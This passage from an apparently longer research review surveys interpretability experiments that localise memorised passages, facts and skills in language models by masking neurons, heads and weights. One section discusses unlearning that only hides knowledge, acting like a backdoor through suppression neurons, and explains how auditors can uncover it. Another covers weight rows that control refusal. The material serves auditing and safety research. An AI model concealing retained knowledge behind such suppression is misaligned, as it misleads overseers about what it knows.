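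Chang and colleagues also use masking to judge the localisation methods, and they give a good reason. An edit can succeed in the wrong place because it can write almost anything into a layer. Zeroing neurons only removes what they contribute, so deleting one passage and no other requires finding the right neurons.

In Pythia 6.9B, zeroing the 0.5% of neurons selected by the Hard Concrete method left the model unable to reproduce, on average, 57.7% of the tokens in the memorised passage being targeted. But every method tested also damaged recall of other memorised passages. Chang and colleagues conclude that the methods find neurons that matter for memorised text but don't isolate the neurons for any one passage. They also had to exclude the lowest layer, because zeroing neurons there harmed recall of all the memorised text.

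Neither test included noise or resampling. The planted sentences would work well for comparing these methods with masking, because the neurons that store them are known and any ranking of neurons can be scored against that set.

### What sets off a memorised passage

Some text that a model can continue word for word was never memorised, so there is no stored copy to find. Huang, Yang and Potts (2024), in *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, looked at rare training passages that Pythia 6.9B could apparently recite. Over half were filled-in templates, and others were number sequences, repetitions or slight variants of common text. In some cases, a copy of the model saved before it had seen the passage could already produce it. *Guess or Recall?* (2025), which studied attention weights in three Pythia models, likewise separates passages that a model guesses from those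 it recalls.

Huang, Yang and Potts avoided this problem by training two models from the same saved copy on almost the same data. Only one model's data included a set of new passages, repeated at intervals, so any difference in how the two models continue those passages must come from training on them.

They first took the model trained on the passages, gave it the opening of one, which they call the trigger, and let it continue. Before each new token, they resampled the stream at one trigger token and one layer, replacing it with the stream from a random piece of text. If the whole passage were held in some state at the trigger, every later token should depend on that state.

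Many tokens in the passage did not depend on the trigger. The share that depended on it fell as the passage went on, and the remaining dependencies often followed grammar. A closing bracket, for example, depended on the opening one. Most of the tokens that depended on the trigger still did in the middle layers, which suggests that the trigger works through fairly abstract features of the text and not only through its exact words. Huang and colleagues conclude that the model memorises information about some of the tokens and fills in the rest as it would in any text.

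The experiment more firmly supports the narrower conclusion that no single state at the trigger holds the whole passage. By the twentieth token, the model has the passage's first 19 tokens as context, and these can be enough to produce the twentieth. A token can therefore be fully memorised and yet no longer depend on the opening. Changing one token at one layer will also miss any information that several trigger tokens share. Resampling all the trigger tokens together would be a stronger test.

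A second experiment copied activations from the model trained on the passages into the model that had never seen them. Without any copying, the second model already predicted about a quarter of the memorised tokens correctly. For the other tokens, copying the final layer's residual stream produced the next memorised token 85% of the time. Copying from any single layer almost never produced four memorised tokens in a row.

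To find out which layers had changed, Huang and colleagues compared copying a layer's input with copying its output:

R = (p_in − p_none) / (p_out − p_none)

Here p is the share of cases that give the memorised token. If p is 10% with nothing copied, 30% with the layer's input copied and 50% with its output copied, then R is 0.5. A high R means that the untrained model's own layer has much the same effect once it has the right input, so little of the memorised text can be stored in that layer's weights.

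R was above 0.5 for most attention and MLP layers, so most of the network handles memorised text with mechanisms it would have had anyway. R was about 0.3 in the MLPs of layers 1 and 3 and the attention blocks of layers 1 and 4. Huang and colleagues think these layers probably store memorised information, although even there the untrained layer could perform part of the function.

They present their results as a challenge to the idea that verbatim memory comes from specific weights, but the R values only partly support that. The two models differ only in their weights, so the passages must be stored somewhere in that difference, and some layers seem to hold more of it than others. The failure to produce four tokens in a row isn't strong evidence against storage in weights, because after the first token or two the untrained model has to retrieve the next one from weights that were never trained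 on it. The results do count against a separate store that could be removed without affecting anything else, which agrees with Chang and colleagues' finding that the neurons for one passage also serve others.

### Facts spread over related neurons

The most recent evidence on facts comes from switching neurons off. In November 2026, Shone and Dunlap reported that a model usually keeps answering a factual question correctly until an experimenter alters many neurons, most of which represent something related to the fact. They conclude that facts are distributed but still readable, and describe recall as running through several interpretable paths.

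This differs greatly from the older view that a handful of knowledge neurons store each fact, but it keeps part of that view, since the values that neurons write are related to the fact. It is also consistent with the possibility that the Obama neuron only detects his name, while many other neurons retrieve particular facts about him.

An experimenter may have to mask many neurons before a model loses a fact, for either of two reasons. Ten neurons may each add 1 to the logit margin while the rest of the network subtracts 5, so the answer survives until the sixth neuron is zeroed. Or two groups of neurons may each be enough alone, so masking has no effect until both are damaged. Zeroing any one neuron alone would lower the margin by 1 in the first case and leave it unchanged in the second. The number of neurons that must be masked therefore measures how robust recall is to masking, not how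 many places store the fact, and noise or donor swaps might give a different number.

### Knowledge that unlearning leaves behind

Developers try to remove private data and hazardous knowledge from models, which is called unlearning. This would be easy if each fact or passage were stored in a few weights of its own, so how well unlearning has worked is further evidence of how far knowledge can be separated from the rest of a model.

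Huang and colleagues tested three methods that had stopped a small model, GPT-Neo 125M, from continuing memorised passages when given a particular prompt. They made about 1,000 altered prompts for each passage by starting or stopping the prompt at a different word, or replacing a word with a similar one. The table gives the average length of the longest correct continuation, out of 50 tokens.

| Unlearning method | Original prompt | Shifted prompts | Reworded prompts |
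|---|---|---|---|
| Training against the passage | 19 | 35 | 31 |
| The same, on few weights | 23 | 36 | 34 |
| Removing neurons | 4 | 14 | 11 |

For the two methods that retrain the model, altering the prompts raised the share of passages that could be extracted in full from 22% to 56%. Some increase was likely, because each figure for the altered prompts is the best of many attempts, but an increase that large in complete passages is hard to explain by lucky guessing. Scores on the same prompts from a model that had never seen the passages would be a useful comparison. Masking, which removes neurons, resisted extraction best, but it often left the model repeating itself on the altered prompts.

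Shone and Dunlap's tests suggested that most unlearning methods only hide knowledge. To look for the cause, they compared each neuron in the retrained models with its counterpart in the original. Where the forgetting extends beyond the training examples, it seems to work much like a backdoor, a behaviour that stays inactive until something in the input triggers it.

Masking can miss knowledge that a model has but suppresses. Suppose a fact adds 4 to the margin for the right answer, and unlearning has created a neuron that subtracts 6 whenever the subject comes up. The margin is −2, so the model answers wrongly. Zeroing the neurons that hold the fact lowers the margin to −6, but the answer is still wrong, so a test that checks only answers would miss those neurons. Zeroing the new neuron raises the margin to 4, and the model answers correctly. Masking can therefore reveal knowledge as well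 as remove it, and an auditor who suspects that a model has suppressed knowledge should look for components whose removal improves its answers.

Some methods try to remove the stored concept itself. *Precise In-Parameter Concept Erasure in Large Language Models* (2025) breaks MLP vectors into interpretable features and removes those tied to a concept from the weights. Accuracy on the concept fell to as little as 7.7%, and the erasure was up to 38% more robust than with leading alternatives. But the earlier experiments by Suslik and colleagues showed that much of an erased subject can return after a little retraining when an edit changes only the MLP layers.

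### Engrams in the weights

Neuroscientists use the word engram for the physical trace that a memory leaves in the brain. Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *AI Engram*, borrow four criteria from that field and apply them to weights. Taking the recognition of cats as the memory, they require the following:

- Specificity: the engram does nothing on images of other things.
- Reactivation: it reproduces the network's own internal states for cats.
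- Sufficiency: adding it to a network that lacks the memory lets that network recognise cats.
- Necessity: subtracting it removes the recognition of cats and leaves the rest.

From these they derive a formula for each weight matrix W:

W_cat = W Σ⁺(Σ⁺ + Σ⁻)⁻¹

Σ⁺ holds the sums of squares and products of the matrix's inputs over cat images, and Σ⁻ holds the same sums over all other images. Suppose two uncorrelated inputs have squares that total 9 and 1 on cat images, and 1 and 9 on the others. The engram then contains 90% of each weight on the first input and 10% of each weight on the second, so subtracting it leaves 10% and 90% of those weights. The formula filters each matrix's inputs and does not change the response to any input pattern that cat images never produce.

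The calculation needs only one pass over the data and no training. Once experimenters have the engrams, they can remove any combination of them by subtraction. In a ResNet-18 trained on ten kinds of small photographs, subtracting one class's engram lowered accuracy on that class but not on the others. Kwon and colleagues report that the method extends to language models.

The evidence comes from masking weights instead of activations. It supports the claim that a network's handling of one class can be separated quite cleanly from its handling of others. It is less clear whether the formula has found a memory, for two reasons. The formula treats the network as blank before training, so all the weights count as learned. It also includes in the engram everything a layer does with cat-like inputs, even general skills such as detecting edges if the layer uses them less on the other images.

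The second reason is that the formula always divides the weights completely. Added together, the ten engrams give back W, apart from directions no image uses. Shuffling the photographs into ten arbitrary groups would also produce ten "engrams", each close to a tenth of the weights. Only the removal test distinguishes the real classes from the arbitrary ones, so the shuffled groups would make a good control. A photograph class is also much broader than a single fact. Dublin and Cork produce very similar inputs in most layers, so a filter on inputs would have far more trouble separating the facts a model stores about each city.

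## Where concepts and skills are found

A language model can solve sums it has never seen, so some part of the network must work out the answers; it can't simply retrieve them as it might retrieve the name of a capital. Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, looked for that part by masking attention heads. When they zeroed five of the 1,024 heads in Llama 3.1 8B, its accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, fell from 78.5% to about 38%.

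The table gives changes in percentage points. The last column averages four tests of general knowledge and language.

| Heads masked | GSM8K | Plain arithmetic | General tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five selected heads, zeroing | −40.6 | −60.2 | −1.0 |
| Five selected heads, mean replacement | −36.3 | −55.4 | −1.0 |
| Five random heads, zeroing | −6.0 | +0.9 | −1.1 |

Replacing a head's output with its mean does about nine-tenths as much damage on GSM8K as zeroing it. The heads therefore seem to matter mainly for the part of their output that varies from one problem to the next.

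Earlier work found that one of these heads, L16H21, tends to attend to the first number in a sum and another, L15H13, to the second. Zeroing these two heads lowered the model's GSM8K score by about 35 points. They may only fetch the numbers for other components to add, in which case masking them would ruin the model's arithmetic even though the addition happens elsewhere. Bair and colleagues also found that the model did badly when they kept the selected heads and zeroed most of the others, so the selected heads are necessary but not sufficient.

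Masking the heads one at a time would have taken 1,024 runs. Bair and colleagues used 100, zeroing a random 2% of the heads in each, and then fitted the equation

accuracy = baseline + sum of the effects of the zeroed heads + error

with a penalty that pushes most of the effects to zero. The equation assumes that effects add up. It would usually miss two heads that back each other up, because there is only about a 4% chance that 100 such runs ever zero a given pair together.

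### Skills, formats and general damage

Some heads matter for almost every task. Zeroing head L1H29 alone cut Llama 3.1 8B's GSM8K score by 77 points and often made the model repeat a single sentence of its working. Bair and colleagues call such heads universal and left them out of the task-specific sets. That choice is reasonable, but it partly explains why zeroing the task-specific sets had little effect on general tests.

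A head can also help the model handle the format of a test. In Llama 3.2 3B, zeroing one head in the first layer reduced accuracy to about chance on a broad multiple-choice exam and on three multiple-choice tests of hazardous knowledge. The model lost only 1.3 points on maths and did as well as before on some other multiple-choice questions. Someone who ran only the biology test might have concluded that the head held knowledge of biology.

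Experiments by Bair and colleagues don't establish how the concentration of skills changes with model size. The researchers conclude that larger models concentrate skills more, because masking five heads lowers their scores by more points. However, a model with a low score has fewer points to lose. As a share of the original GSM8K score, the loss fell with size in the Llama models, from 69% with 1 billion parameters to 62% with 3 billion and 52% with 8 billion. The three Qwen models show no steady trend. Five heads are also a larger fraction of a small model, which makes the sizes harder to compare.

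### Neurons shared by similar tasks

*Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* looks for skills in neurons instead of heads. It covers 46 tasks in four domains that rely on different networks in the human brain: language, formal reasoning (such as arithmetic, logic and code), physical reasoning and social reasoning. It studies six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters.

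Each task consists of pairs of problems that differ slightly but have different answers, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16. The researchers used attribution patching to estimate how much each neuron contributes to the difference, and selected the top 0.1% for each task. They then gave the model a second task and replaced those neurons' activations with their values on the other problem in the pair. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 points when the two tasks came from the same domain, and by 2.5 when they came from different domains.

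The researchers repeated this test in Qwen2.5-32B with mean replacement and zeroing. Each cell gives the drop on other tasks in the same domain, then the drop on tasks in other domains.

| Domain of the masked neurons | Paired problem | Mean | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 19.6 / 0.4 | 6.2 / 0.6 | 8.5 / 0.7 |
| Formal | 32.9 / 2.7 | 8.0 / 0.6 | 6.2 / 0.7 |
| Physical | 14.9 / 3.6 | 1.8 / 0.6 | 3.7 / 0.6 |
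| Social | 5.6 / 1.5 | 1.9 / 0.6 | 1.5 / 0.6 |

Neurons matter more within their own domain with every method, but the size of the effect depends on the method. Replacing the selected neurons' activations with their mean or with zero caused only 12–43% of the drop caused by substituting activations from the paired problem. The paired problem has a different answer, so its activations push the model towards a wrong one, while a constant only removes information. The selected neurons can evidently have a large effect on the model's answer, but the model mostly works without the information they carry.

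The separation also depends on how many neurons the researchers include. With the top 5% instead of the top 0.1%, the drops in Qwen2.5-32B were 43.0 points within a domain and 16.6 across domains, a much smaller ratio.

Tasks might share neurons because their answers are similar, even if the model reasons about them differently. The researchers scored neurons only at the last token of the prompt, just before the answer, where a neuron that helps write numbers would contribute to any sum, however the model worked it out. They ruled out similar prompt wording as an explanation, but their check doesn't cover similar answers. The objection is weaker for the arithmetic tasks, because problems written in digits and in words rely on many of the same neurons.

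In GPT-2 small, which can do the language tasks but not most of the others, the same procedure separated language from the rest but did not separate the three kinds of reasoning. The test problems alone therefore don't produce the full pattern.

### Whether the parts found for one task are specific to it

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* reaches a less clear-cut conclusion from six tasks and five models with up to 4 billion parameters. For each example of a task, it selects the 10% of the model's parts with the highest attribution scores. The task's circuit consists of the parts selected in at least half of the examples. The study does this once with whole attention heads and MLP blocks, and once with single neurons.

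To test whether a circuit is specific, the researchers compare two drops in accuracy on the same task:

specificity gap = drop from masking its own circuit − average drop from masking other tasks' circuits

| | Heads and MLP blocks | Neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Specificity gap with zeroing (points) | 0.7 | 29.4 |
| Specificity gap with mean replacement (points) | 1.6 | 36.1 |
| Median share of one example's parts that are in the task's circuit | 88.6% | 3.9% |

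Masking another task's circuit of heads or blocks harms performance on a task almost as much as masking the task's own circuit. Circuits made of neurons are much more specific to their task, but they include very little of what the model uses on any one example. Both findings hold whether masking sets activations to zero or replaces them with their mean.

This may be compatible with the result for five heads. In Llama 3.2 3B, 17 parts belonged to the circuits of all six tasks, and 14 of them were MLP blocks. Each block contains 8,192 neurons, so two tasks can use different neurons in the same block and still appear to share a component. Bair and colleagues masked only heads and excluded those that every task needs. Addition was also the exception in the circuit study. Masking only the parts that addition didn't share with a second task cut the model's accuracy by 95% on addition and 25% on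 other tasks.

The low figure for neurons matters for the study of four domains, which sums each neuron's scores over all the examples of a task. A neuron can therefore reach the top 0.1% by scoring very high on a few examples. The resulting set may describe the task as a whole even though no single problem uses most of its neurons.

Such a set can miss features that the model needs for individual sentences. The circuit study repeated its tests on the sentences about Mary and John in Gemma-2-2B, using sparse autoencoder features. Zeroing the 256 features that recurred across these sentences left accuracy at 100%, but zeroing the most important features of each individual sentence made the right name at least 100,000 times less probable. The researchers conclude that the recurring features represent the sentence template, while the features that select the name differ from one sentence to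 the next.

The feature circuits were about as specific as the neuron circuits and a tenth of the size. Much of the size difference comes from the selection rule. The study took 10% of all 239,616 neurons, but only 10% of the features that changed between paired prompts, which numbered at most about 31,000. The result therefore conflicts less than it seems to with Arora and colleagues, who found that neurons give circuits as sparse as features do.

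The circuits depended more on the attribution method than on the task. For the same task, two attribution methods produced circuits of heads and blocks with an overlap of 0.23, where 1 would mean identical circuits. With one of those methods, the circuits for two different tasks had an overlap of 0.56.

### A stable ranking can be wrong

In *Faithfulness to Refusal*, Eswar, Seth and colleagues (2026) tested whether researchers can pick the better method by checking which one gives the same ranking each time. They used each method to rank rows of weight matrices, where each row produces one number in a layer's output. They then zeroed the 30% of rows that each method ranked as least important. If a method ranks rows well, removing these should do little damage.

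The table gives results for Llama 3.1 8B. Stability is the rank correlation between a ranking based on 8 samples of text and one based on 128.

| Ranking method | Stability | Perplexity after zeroing |
|---|---|---|
| Weight size combined with input size | 0.9998 | 360,083 |
| Average activation | 0.994 | 139,874 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.965 | 97.8 |
| Relevance propagation | 0.913 | 830 |

Relevance propagation passes credit for the output back through the network, one layer at a time. It gave the least stable ranking of the four methods, yet it did far less damage than the two most stable ones. Those two are stable because eight samples are enough to estimate how active a row usually is, but activity is a poor guide to importance. Repeating a measurement can reveal random error but not whether the method measures the right thing.

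### Why a sufficient set is not a unique location

Eswar and colleagues also looked for rows whose removal makes a model refuse harmful requests. Integrated gradients and relevance propagation selected largely different rows, but zeroing either set was enough to produce refusals, while zeroing random rows in the same layers was not.

To see how this can happen, suppose ten rows each add 1 to a model's score for complying with a request, and the score for refusing is fixed at 5.5. The model complies, because 10 is higher than 5.5. Zeroing any of the 252 possible sets of five from these ten rows lowers the score for complying to 5, so the model refuses. One method might find rows 1 to 5 and another rows 6 to 10. These sets have no row in common, but both would pass every test of sufficiency, while random rows from elsewhere in the same layers would fail.

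In this example, ten rows contribute to refusal and any five are enough. No row belongs to every sufficient set, so neither method has found a single place that controls refusal. An experimenter who stops after the first successful set would miss the other five rows. To find them, the experimenter could exclude the first set and search again, or use several methods and look for the components they all select.

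Bair and colleagues compared four ways of finding heads for the maths benchmark GSM8K in Llama 3.1 8B, two of which masked heads one at a time. Each method produced a list of five heads. All four lists included L15H13 and L16H21, which earlier researchers had also found by studying arithmetic directly. The other three heads mostly changed from list to list. The evidence is therefore much stronger for these two heads than for a group of five.

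### How many neurons a model uses at once

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata disputes the common view that single neurons mix unrelated concepts. Such mixing might also make skills hard to locate. From preliminary checks of Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neuron poles (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation) have one main job. The figure depends on how weak an activation must be to be ignored, and on what counts as one job.

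Even if every neuron had a single function, a concept could be spread over many neurons. Cammarata describes a small image model with one neuron for many kinds of car, and a larger one with separate neurons for specific cars. All of these neurons are easy to interpret, but to remove the concept of a car from the larger model, someone would have to find all of its car neurons.

The earlier experiment by Tigges and colleagues suggests roughly how many neurons a model needs at once. In each layer, they kept only the 320 strongest of the 4,096 neurons in the experts chosen for a token, and the loss rose by 2.9%. If the original loss were 2, the model would give the actual next token about 6% less probability.

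They also masked neurons and replaced their activations with values that a language model had predicted from written descriptions of the neurons alone. For strong activations, this repaired 73% of the damage that they considered repairable. This is a more demanding test than checking whether a description sounds right, because the predicted activations have to work inside the network.

The figure of 320 leaves out the shared expert in each layer, which processes every token and which Goodfire left untouched. inneratom-ai counted the shared experts' neurons too and found that the same rule keeps about 18% of the active neurons, compared with 7.8% of those in the chosen experts. When inneratom-ai ranked all the neurons together, the model needed 12% of them to limit the rise in loss to 2.9%.

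In inneratom-ai's wider test of 23 models, the number of neurons needed also grew with model size outside the Gemma 3 family. The table shows the smallest and largest model in each family of non-mixture-of-experts models.

| Family | Parameters | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
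| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

In every family, the larger models needed more neurons than the smaller ones, but these made up a smaller share of the model's total. In Gemma 3, the total number of neurons grew 36-fold, which far outweighed the fall in the share. Whether this counts as more concentrated depends on the purpose. The falling share supports the claim that larger models are sparser, but the rising number makes it harder to explain a prediction neuron by neuron.

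Some of the apparent selectivity of expert neurons may also come from the router, which assigns tokens to experts. If an expert receives only similar tokens, its neurons will respond to a narrow range of text. In two mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai grouped tokens by similarity without using the router, and neurons looked almost as selective within those groups. inneratom-ai has not yet run this check on the model Goodfire studied.

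Loss on ordinary text is as poor a measure of rare skills as it is of rare facts. Running the maths problems or the 46 reasoning tasks with only the strongest neurons active would show whether this preserves the skills as well as it preserves the loss.

### What randomly perturbing the discarded neurons would add

Both sparsity results come from zeroing, which barely changes a neuron that is already weak. The small rise in loss therefore doesn't show how the model would respond if those neurons became active.

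Adding noise to the discarded neurons would test whether later layers rely on those neurons being inactive. If a neuron fires only on French text, its inactivity is evidence that the current text isn't French. Zeroing preserves that evidence, whereas strong noise replaces it with a false sign of French. A large effect would mean that the discarded neurons can't be treated as irrelevant, even if few neurons are active at once.

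Adding weak noise, no larger than the discarded activations, would instead test whether the model can tolerate errors of that size. The experimenter would need to scale the noise separately for each neuron.

Resampling could reveal discarded neurons that cancel each other out, which zeroing them all at once would miss. The experimenter could replace each neuron's activation with its activation at another token where it is also weak, using a different token for each neuron. Two neurons that had contributed x and −x would then contribute x₁ and −x₂, which no longer cancel.

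If the weak activations average zero, vary independently and have small, roughly linear effects, this kind of resampling should produce about twice the Kullback–Leibler divergence that zeroing does. A much larger divergence would suggest that the discarded neurons normally cancel each other out. Keeping only the 320 strongest would then preserve the model's predictions but leave out part of how it makes them.
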